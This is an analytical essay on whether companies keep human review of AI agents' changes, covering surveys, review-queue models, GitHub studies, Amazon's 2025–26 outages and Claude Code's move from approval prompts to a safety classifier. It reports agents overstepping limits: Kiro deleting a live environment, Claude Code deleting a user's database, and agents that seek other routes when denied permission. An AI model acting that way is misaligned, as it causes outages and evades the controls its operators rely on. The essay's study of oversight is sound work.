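In 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether a person must approve changes before they reach a live system. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the answers from firms that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they already allowed certain changes based on automated evaluation alone, or were building their systems to allow this within a year. In August that share fell to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

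The August survey had 140 respondents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports 108 for July. A June survey of 157 enterprises, described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), appears to count all of them, including any without autonomous agents, so its figures are best compared with August's figures for all firms.

| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Firms counted | Already allow it | Building towards it | Total |
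|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | All | 34% | 33% | 66% |
| July | 108 | Those with autonomous agents | – | – | 75% |
| August | 140 | Those with autonomous agents | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| August | 140 | All | 27% | 20% | 47% |

In August, 84% of respondents worked at firms with autonomous agents or were unsure. If the share was the same in July, July's 75% corresponds to about 63% of all firms. The monthly figures for all firms would then be roughly 66%, 63% and 47%.

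The drop between July and August is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap that wide between random samples of these sizes less than once in 100 times. But the samples were not random. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part. The groups differed in at least one way, since the share of final purchasing decision-makers rose from 44% to 53%. That cannot explain the drop, because decision-makers were more willing than average to do without review in both months. Among them, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%.

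The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys. Plumb contrasts this growth with the falling support for unreviewed changes. But companies seldom adopt new testing software that fast, so the jump suggests that the August survey reached a different set of firms rather than that companies changed their policies. Two surveys of different volunteers cannot establish a trend, and VentureBeat would need to ask the same companies the same question several times to find one.

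Most of the decline was in firms' plans. Between June and August, the share of all firms that already allowed unreviewed changes went from 34% to 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share working towards allowing them fell from 33% to 20%. The permission covers only specific low-risk agents or changes, and a company gives up far less slack by letting an agent fix a website typo without review than by letting it alter payment software. The survey question covers changes to a system, so a company could review every update to its refund agent and still let the agent pay refunds unsupervised.

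VentureBeat's data do not show why opinion might have shifted, but frequent failures are one possible cause. In June, half of the firms said that an agent or AI feature had passed their internal tests and then failed a customer within the past year. In August, 61% of firms that test before release said the same. Under Cook and Rasmussen's model, painful failures would lead companies to restore checks. But Renascence reports that in the July survey, firms that had experienced such a failure were moving faster towards removing people from deployment decisions. That could be because they used more agents, since a company with many agents has more opportunities for failure and more reviewing to automate.

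These failure figures show that automated tests miss faults, but not how many they miss. A company with one failure in 1,000 released changes counts the same as a company with one failure in two. The surveys also did not measure how many faults human reviewers caught, so they cannot show what a company loses when it replaces a reviewer with a test.

VentureBeat's October survey covered the work involved in replacing the model inside a working application. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents' companies had replaced a model in the past year, and that 70% of those needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. Changing one part forced changes in others, but the parts were not tightly coupled, since a company can usually choose when to switch and can return to the old model if the new one disappoints.

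### Approval, capacity and the power to stop

Other surveys from the second half of 2026 suggest that human approval remains common but companies apply it selectively. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents planned to pursue autonomous IT and 77% required human approval. The 45% in the title of Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) includes executives who have no human oversight of AI at all. The two results are compatible because a company that reviews only high-stakes actions still requires human approval. Both surveys come from software vendors, and neither shows how well the approvals work.

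Reviewing only high-stakes actions can make sense when reviewers are scarce. If the refund shop sent every refund above $200 to a clerk, the clerk would see the $400 payment for a $40 kettle. But 1,000 wrongful refunds of $40 each would go through without review.

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that human review is much more widespread, with people verifying 69% of agents' decisions. At a minute per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would need eleven and a half hours of review. Unless a company has that capacity, either the true share is lower or many of the checks are nominal. Spending plans don't suggest that companies are rushing to add reviewers. In VentureBeat's August survey, 30% of respondents expected human review to receive the largest increase in their reliability budget, almost the same as July's 31%, even though the share of agent-using firms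 planning to keep human review had doubled. If agents produce more work for the same number of reviewers, the reviewers will have less time for each case.

*IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes) reports that 75% of the 1,667 senior executives IBM surveyed from April to June 2026 said governance, risk or compliance had held up AI-driven action. This is evidence that slack exists and that managers have a reason to cut it. Whether they should depends on what the delays prevented, which the figure does not measure. People who are dissatisfied with controls also do not always want fewer of them. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

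Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that 21% of enterprises cannot halt such spending in real time. At those companies, approval before the run starts may be the last chance to limit the bill.

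## Code review when agents write the changes

In code review, a person other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and can ask for corrections, approve it or reject it. An approved change is then merged, or added to the main version of the program. Software records when each change arrives, who comments on it and when it is merged, so these records show what happens to a review step as its workload grows.

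Agents raise the number of changes while the number of reviewers stays the same. *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), by DX, a firm that sells developer analytics, reports that AI wrote 24% of code in the last quarter of 2025 and 52.7% in the second quarter of 2026, in a sample of over 500 companies. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes an analysis at Uber which found that heavy users of AI agents propose 52% more changes than their colleagues, but the analysis did not cover quality. Employers encourage the use of AI. A manager at Meta told Orosz that an engineer's AI usage now counts in performance reviews.

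### How a review queue fills up

The simplest model of a queue has a single server, which here stands for the whole review team. If the team can review μ changes an hour and λ changes arrive, the mean time between a change's arrival and the end of its review is

T = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and independently, that the team reviews them one at a time, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely around their average. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a change and that arrivals stay below capacity long enough for the queue to settle. The table applies the formula to a team that can review 10 changes an hour.

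| Changes arriving per hour | Utilisation | Mean time per change | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 |

A review takes six minutes on average in every row, and the rest of the total time is waiting. Going from 9 arrivals an hour to 9.5 adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the total time. Above 10 arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit. At 11, it grows by about eight changes every working day.

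In the first row, the team is free 40% of the time, so it can absorb a burst of changes or spend half an hour on a puzzling one. In the last row, it is free 5% of the time. Nobody dismissed a reviewer or relaxed a rule, and the written policy still requires a person to review every change.

The assumptions affect the exact waits more than the pattern. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. Five reviewers who each need half an hour per change also have a capacity of 10 an hour, and their changes wait about 4 minutes at 6 arrivals an hour and about 105 minutes at 9.5. Waits are longer when changes arrive in bunches, as they may when a developer sets several agents to work at once.

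### Four ways to shorten the queue

A team with 9.5 arrivals an hour can get back to 15 minutes per change by adding reviewers, accepting fewer changes, reviewing less deeply or exempting some changes from review. The next table compares these options for a 40-hour week. It assumes that 5% of changes contain a fault, that a six-minute review catches 80% of faults and that a faster one catches 60%. All three figures are invented. Before it used agents, the team had 6 arrivals an hour and missed 2.4 faulty changes a week.

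| Response | What it takes | Faulty changes missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Capacity of 13.5 changes an hour | 3.8 |
| Fewer changes | 6 arrivals an hour | 2.4 |
| Shallower reviews | About 4.4 minutes per review | 7.6 |
| Exempting changes at random | 37% of changes skip review | 9.4 |
| Exempting low-risk changes (1% faulty) | 37% of changes skip review | 4.9 |

Adding reviewers restores the team's spare time and keeps coupling as loose as it was. But this team would need 35% more reviewers, and they must understand the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. It quotes a practitioner who points out that review capacity grows with headcount, while AI multiplies each developer's output. Companies can instead move programmers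 from writing code to reviewing it, but many programmers in the sample find reviewing draining, and some expect the coding skills they need for good reviewing to fade.

Accepting fewer changes loosens coupling, since fewer unfinished changes can conflict. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the build-tool company CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, recommends limits on work in progress, an idea from Toyota's factories. It relies on Little's law. Under Little's law, the average time an item spends in a stable system equals the number of items in the system divided by the number finished per unit of time. If a team finishes 10 changes a week, each takes two weeks on average when 20 are in progress, and four weeks if agents raise that to 40. The limit has to cover the size of changes as well as their number, or developers will bundle several into one that is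 harder to review and affects more of the system if it fails.

Reviewers sometimes limit agent changes by not responding to them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that found abandonment by reviewers was among the main reasons agent changes were rejected, along with duplicates and failed builds or tests. An abandoned change cannot harm the live system, though the work that went into it may be lost.

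Shallower review is the easiest response because a reviewer can adopt it without a budget or permission. Agarwal and colleagues found that it is the reaction practitioners describe most often. One wrote that engineers with 200 AI-generated changes to review in a single work cycle are "skimming, not reading". In the example, the team would need to cut only about a minute and a half from each review. Coupling tightens because more faults pass through review, yet the records show the same approvals as before. If reviews become shallow enough, they are a check in name only.

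An exemption removes the pause for some changes and protects it for the rest. Coupling tightens for the exempt changes, and how much that matters depends on how well the team chooses which changes to exempt. In the table, a good sorting rule misses about half as many faults as a random one. Faros, another firm that sells engineering analytics, recommends in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) that humans review security-sensitive code and customer-facing services, and that AI agents may review lower-risk code. Under its recommendation, every change should pass one review or the other. DX reports that Dropbox has agents rate the risk of each change, while the developer and reviewer still decide how to respond.

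### Faster delivery, more failures

DORA, a research group at Google, runs an annual survey that covers throughput (how fast teams deliver software) and instability (problems with the quality and reliability of their releases). In 2024, it found that a 25-point rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) report in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* that the 2025 survey drew nearly 5,000 responses. In that survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that it was still associated with higher instability.

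That combination is consistent with teams gaining speed by checking less, but also with other explanations, such as agents writing worse code or being used most by teams that already took risks. The survey compared people who reported more AI use with otherwise similar people who reported less, and it did not follow teams as they adopted the tools. Google sells AI coding tools, though the finding on instability is unlikely to help it sell them.

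Data recorded by software avoid some weaknesses of surveys. Faros analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Merged changes per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a change | +51% |
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
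| Median time in review | +442% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31% |
| Incidents per merged change | +243% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |

In the queueing model, a small rise in volume can increase review time this much. If reviewers were initially busy 83% of the time, 16% more changes would raise that to 97% and make each change take 5.4 times as long. But in the model, almost all of the added time is spent waiting for a review to begin. Faros found that the wait for a first review grew much less than the time in review, which suggests that larger changes and repeated rounds of correction also contributed.

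The two incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and incidents per change by 243%, the number of changes must have fallen by more than half, yet merged changes per developer rose. Faros evidently averaged the measures separately, perhaps over different sets of teams, so it would be a mistake to combine them or treat the larger figure as the overall rise in failures.

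The rise in changes merged without review is relative, so it could mean an increase from 10% of changes to 13%. If Faros counted these changes instead of calculating their share, part of the rise reflects more merging overall, and the share rose by only about 13% in relative terms. In either case, more code entered the main version without review. It is unclear whether anyone decided to allow this.

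Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed the same. A team's highest AI use usually comes later than its lowest, so layoffs, deadlines or new products could explain some of the differences. Agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the changes, so the data mostly describe developers working with AI and provide little evidence about pipelines in which agents propose changes on their own.

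*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, gives incident figures nearly identical to those from Faros but attributes them to DORA's 2026 report on returns from AI. They probably come from Faros and should not count as a second measurement. According to the same post, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in the DORA report's own model, a far smaller increase.

CircleCI's records show work piling up before it reaches the main version. In February, CircleCI (2026) reported that the median team's activity had grown by 15% on feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare changes, but had fallen by 7% on the main version. Only 70.8% of automated builds and tests on the main version succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. *More code, less delivery*, an independent critique, argues that activity on feature branches should not count as delivery,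 and that AI was adding unfinished work for 95% of teams.

In July, CircleCI (2026) reported that the success rate had recovered to 76.7% in the second quarter, still below its mid-80s level in 2023 and 2024. Confident Commit reports that by August teams were also repairing broken main versions sooner while running more checks. But work on feature branches had grown by 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% on the main version, so the backlog can keep growing while automated checks improve. The improvement is some evidence that teams under pressure don't always give up checking, although automated tests and human reviewers look for different things.

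### Whether reviewers look less closely

The most direct evidence on review depth comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Yu and colleagues split each person's record into an early and a late half:

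- The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.
- The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.
- Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

An overloaded queue would produce roughly this pattern of longer waits followed by lighter reviews. In the same projects, approvals of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while approvals of agent-written changes rose, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The agents' changes did not get smaller either.

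Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers grew used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, because reviewers would have fewer corrections to ask for, and the study's four main agents all received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts somewhat against better code as the explanation. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and cannot rule this explanation out. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approvals, but for the same 400 reviewers in the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

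Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their GitHub sample, over half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for changes written by people.

Both results could be true, because one concerns how closely people review and the other whether they review at all. Reviewers who take on changes that nobody used to check will have less time for each. The periods also differ, since the data from Yu and colleagues end at about the time when unreviewed changes begin to fall.

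Even basic counts of review depend on whether a developer who asks an agent for a change and then checks the result counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person who checked the change in 40.1% of agent-written changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's, they found, depends entirely on how this developer is counted. Another study, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent-written changes.

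Merging is also a poor sign of what a review accomplished. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed proposals from agents and inspected 717 by hand. Reviewers had visibly intervened, through feedback or by editing the code themselves, in 15.4% of the merged ones. The others may have been sound, or the reviewers may have missed their faults. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Human involvement appears to be much more common with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which people revised nearly half of Claude Code's merged changes before merging them. It also cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that merging is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

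None of these studies measured how many faults reviewers catch. That would take an experiment in which researchers plant known faults in changes and vary the reviewers' workload.

### Teams that coped and automated reviewers

Many teams adopted AI without more of their changes failing. In *AI's impact on quality*, Reock used DX's 2025 data on about 43,000 engineers at nearly 100 companies. On average, the share of changes that failed was 0.11 percentage points lower among engineers who used AI than among those who did not. Across companies, the difference ranged from almost 2 points lower to almost 3 points higher, against a typical failure rate of 4%. Reock suggests that training, existing habits and the size and complexity of the code could explain this range, but did not test it. The data predate the sharp rise in AI-written code that DX measured in 2026.

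Google's DORA survey report, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), sorts teams into seven groups. The two best, with about 40% of respondents, deliver quickly and have few failures, and Google concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. The groups show that speed and stability can go together, but they don't show that a team can double its output without adding review capacity. Faros disputes the related claim that good engineering practices protect a team, because in its data the well-run organisations deteriorated as much as the rest.

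Automated reviewers can add capacity without hiring. In Faros's sample, AI agents reviewed 25% of changes, up from none in its previous dataset. The agents can respond within minutes. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say they are strongest where people struggle, such as tracing a security hole across several files. One practitioner claims the commercial tool CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, with a false positive rate of 15%. Others say such tools catch style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

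If the 82% held for real faults, adding an automated reviewer would more than make up for the hastier human reviews in the earlier example. With those reviews alone, the team misses 7.6 of the 19 faulty changes it receives each week. With the tool as well, it would miss about 1.4 if the tool and the reviewers missed faults independently, and about 3.4 if the reviewers caught nothing that the tool had missed. The second figure, still less than half of 7.6, may be closer to the truth when one language model checks another's code, since models tend to share errors.

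The tool would also add work. If it wrongly flagged 15% of sound changes, the team would get 54 false alarms a week along with about 16 real ones. Dismissing the false alarms at six minutes each would take 5.4 hours, but reviewers who are busy for 95% of a 40-hour week have only two hours to spare.

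## Amazon's outages and the return of two-person review

Code review usually happens before a change joins the main version of a program. A company can also require a second person's approval for changes to a live system, where mistakes affect customers immediately. Amazon tightened these approval rules twice in early 2026, after outages that its existing rules had not prevented. Newspapers linked some of the outages to AI tools, but Amazon rejected much of that account.

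### The deletion in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an outage in mainland China hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The Financial Times reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" that the live service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

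AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. The Financial Times reported that the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. It found the same in another incident, which involved the AI assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

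Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells these AI tools to its cloud customers, which makes stories about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome.

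The two accounts of the December outage are mostly consistent. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company saying that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. If so, either someone had switched that prompt off or the engineer approved the deletion.

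A second approver might well have stopped the deletion, because a plan to delete a live environment is easier to question than a wrong digit in a settings file. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. Peer review can catch people's mistakes as well as agents', so the rule is consistent with Amazon's explanation of simple user error, though The Decoder sees some tension between them. The rule does suggest that Amazon thought one engineer had been able to do too much alone.

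The gap in review may have opened when AWS gave agents their users' permissions, without anyone removing a second approval to save time. An engineer who deletes a system by hand can reconsider between commands, while an agent with the same permissions can run every command without pausing. Giving agents those permissions would then have tightened the coupling between steps.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident. The programmer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update his own website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete, and deleted it along with the database. Grigorev later wrote that letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish had removed the safety checks. AWS support helped him restore the data.

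### Two retail outages in March 2026

The March outages hit Amazon's online store, not its cloud business. According to internal documents reported by Business Insider, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March, to which Q contributed, and 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March, after a single operator made a change without going through the formal approval process.

Amazon's website and app were down for nearly six hours on 5 March, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. That outage accounts for 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents, and its reported explanation does not involve AI.

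| | December 2025 | 2 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AWS Cost Explorer, one region | Retail shop | Retail shop |
| Reported damage | 13-hour interruption | About 120,000 lost orders | 6.3 million lost orders |
| Reported role of AI | Kiro deleted the environment | Q contributed | None |
| Reported gap in approval | No second approver | Unclear | Formal process not used |

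On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's technical infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting to the outages. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Nolan cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting. Amazon may have removed it to protect its AI tools or to correct a misleading draft. The second explanation has some support, since AI seems to have played no part in the outage that lost the most orders.

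In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, presumably the one on 2 March, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems had let the engineer's error "have broader impact than it should have".

In Amazon's account, an engineer acted on the AI tool's mistaken advice and carried the error into the live system. Having an engineer involved was a safeguard only if they could check the advice independently, and the obvious place to check was the wiki where the error came from. A colleague reviewing the change might have caught the error if they knew the current procedure, but would probably have approved it if they relied on the same wiki.

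### The 90-day reset

Amazon responded with a 90-day "reset" of the rules for about 335 critical systems. According to Business Insider, each change to these systems needed two reviewers and written documentation, and had to pass automated checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell described the plan to staff as "controlled friction". The added steps were a deliberate buffer between an engineer's decision to change a system and its effect on shoppers.

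By a rough calculation, the extra reviews would roughly pay for themselves if they prevented one outage a year like the one on 5 March. Suppose each of the 335 systems receives ten changes a week, a review takes 15 minutes, and one reviewer was the norm before. The second reviewer then adds about 840 hours a week, the work of 21 full-time engineers. At $150 an hour, this costs about $6.5 million a year. The 5 March outage cost Amazon $6.3 million if the company earns $1 on each order and never recovers a lost one.

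The numbers of systems and lost orders are the only real figures in the calculation, and many shoppers probably bought the same things later. The calculation also leaves out the harm from delaying good changes, which rises steeply when reviewers are already close to full capacity.

More reviewers alone would not have prevented the outage on 5 March, because the operator did not use the existing approval process. An operator can bypass two reviewers as easily as one unless the deployment software blocks unapproved changes. The automated checks may therefore have been the more valuable part of the reset, provided that they enforced the approval rule.

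Amazon could also limit the damage from a bad change, without adding reviewers, by releasing it to a few shoppers first. The shop lost just over a million orders an hour on 5 March. If the faulty change had reached only 1% of shoppers for the first hour, and someone had then noticed the fault and reversed the change, the loss would have been about 11,000 orders. Some changes can't be released in stages, but for those that can, the wait between stages acts as a buffer.

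### How the reset fits Amazon's denial

Amazon denied that it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". This is consistent with the reported reset, which applied to particular systems, whatever tools an engineer used. An engineer who changed the checkout software would need two reviewers even without using AI, and one who used Q on a minor internal tool would face no new requirement.

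Amazon's statement is therefore literally compatible with the reset, but a reader could easily take it to mean that approvals had not changed. A new approval rule did apply to everyone who worked on a critical system, including engineers who used AI.

The denial conflicts more directly with the Financial Times, which reported that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get approval from a more senior colleague for AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune no such requirement existed. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon did not adopt, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the rule for critical systems. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims but does not say which.

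A review rule for all changes was better suited to these outages than one aimed at AI. By Amazon's account, reviewing only AI-written code would have missed all of the March incidents. Reviewing all AI-assisted changes might have caught the mistake on 2 March but not the far more expensive one on 5 March. That approach would also depend on engineers reporting their AI use, because a change shows little trace of AI when someone reads a chatbot's advice and then types the command.

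### Usage targets and job cuts

Amazon was pressing its engineers to use AI during this period. Engadget reports that after the company launched Kiro in July 2025, its leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, a developer counts towards the goal by using AI once a week. One question to a chatbot would be enough, so the target alone gives developers little reason to skip a review.

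Some employees felt pressure to use AI much more. Fortune (2026) quotes a worker who described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon had said that how much employees used AI would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway. Employees had built KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their use of AI. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

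Amazon shut KiroRank down in late May 2026, while the reset was probably still in force. Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon replaced the count of tokens, the units of text a model processes, with a measure called "normalised deployments". This is meant to show how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. It should discourage pointless requests, but if it rewards developers for releasing more changes, it may add more to reviewers' workload than the leaderboard did.

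In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warns that they could do harm if teams treated them as targets. A review target would be especially awkward because reviewers could meet it by approving changes faster. Terkowitz nevertheless says these measures correlate well with the results Amazon cares about, and urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible.

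Job cuts could have weakened review more directly, by leaving engineers less time to check colleagues' changes. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that, because of the cuts, their units had to handle more "Sev2s" (incidents that need a rapid response to avoid an outage) each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

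Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. That would be a serious problem if Amazon had cut engineers who knew the critical systems, but Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and the January total does not show how many reviewers left.

The timing does not settle the matter either. Roytburg describes a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, so the layoffs that October cannot have started it, although they could have made it worse. Amazon had also cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. Kiro's launch in July fits the start of the pattern better, but a company of Amazon's size changes in many other ways over three months.

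A larger AWS outage in October 2025 had no reported link to AI agents. It lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Quinn is scathing about Amazon's response but does not think its outages have been unusually frequent or severe.

There is little testimony about how carefully Amazon's engineers review code. One anonymous engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its records could test both statements if they show how often changes skipped approval before and after the push to use AI, and how often approved and unapproved changes caused incidents. An increase in skipped approvals on the teams with the strongest pressure or the deepest cuts would support the economic claim.

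The available evidence shows gaps in approval but not how they arose. The second approval was missing in December, and an operator went around the formal process in March. Both gaps could be years old. Amazon's response fits Cook and Rasmussen's model, in which a painful accident makes an organisation restore its margin in a single step. But a company under no production pressure would also fix a gap that had just lost it millions of orders.

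### After the 90 days

If the reset began with the meeting on 10 March, it was due to end around 8 June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether the two-reviewer rule lapsed, continued or became permanent. AWS announced no end date for the peer review it introduced after the Kiro incident. A company may make such a rule temporary because it plans to replace reviewers with better software, or only because it wants to return to normal speed.

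Later events give little sign of which happened. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, reports that layoffs in October reached retail engineering teams. According to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* (2026), shoppers reported problems with the website and app on Black Friday, but Amazon did not confirm an outage. Complaints are a poor measure of damage. Rogelberg reports just over 22,000 user reports during the March outage, when Amazon was losing millions of orders.

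Around the time the reset was due to end, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, publicly questioned how much human review can achieve. In an interview with The Register, he said that having a human approve an agent's actions "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, which is based on that interview, presents his view as Amazon's position, and its headline is stronger than his wording.

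Brandwine compared the reviewer to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, becomes less careful and eventually misses a real emergency. He expects people who approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, doing a good job at first, then an okay one, and quickly after that a poor one. His argument rests on experience and analogy. The rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub are consistent with it, though better code could also explain them.

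The objection applies most strongly to people who approve a stream of small actions. An engineer who occasionally reviews a change to a critical system has more reason to pay attention. But if the requests become routine, a second reviewer may not make up for the lost attention. If habit cut the share of faults each reviewer catches from 80% to 40%, two reviewers who missed faults independently would together catch 64%, less than the 80% that one attentive reviewer would catch.

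Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible. This gives people a reason to set agents up carefully, but logging a bad action does not delay it for review.

Amazon therefore also restricts what agents can do. It sets a maximum level of access for each agent, generates narrower permissions for each task, and uses fixed rules that prohibit destructive actions. If a rule against deleting live environments had covered Kiro in December, it could have stopped the deletion without a reviewer and without slowing other work.

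Such a rule has to cover every route to the same result. Brandwine described agents that are asked to upgrade a database and become fixated on deleting and recreating it, much as Kiro reportedly did with Cost Explorer's environment. Telling an agent that it lacks permission does not help, he said, because it looks for another way. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live system has worked much better, but that still relies on the agent to act on the explanation. Brandwine said Amazon accepts some of this danger because it weighs the risk of using untested software against "the risk of falling behind".

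## Approval prompts in Claude Code and their replacement

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be used to test Brandwine's prediction that people soon grow careless about approving an agent's actions. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. For most users, a language model called a classifier now makes these decisions by judging whether an action is safe and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's published figures on both the users and the classifier allow a rough estimate of what the lost slack was worth.

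Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent proposes a command, then waits for the developer to read it and approve or refuse it. This pause is a buffer between the agent's decision and its effect. It lasts until the developer responds, which may take a few seconds, or all night if the developer has gone home.

### How users treated the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in five months.

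Anthropic's explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% of them were harmless.

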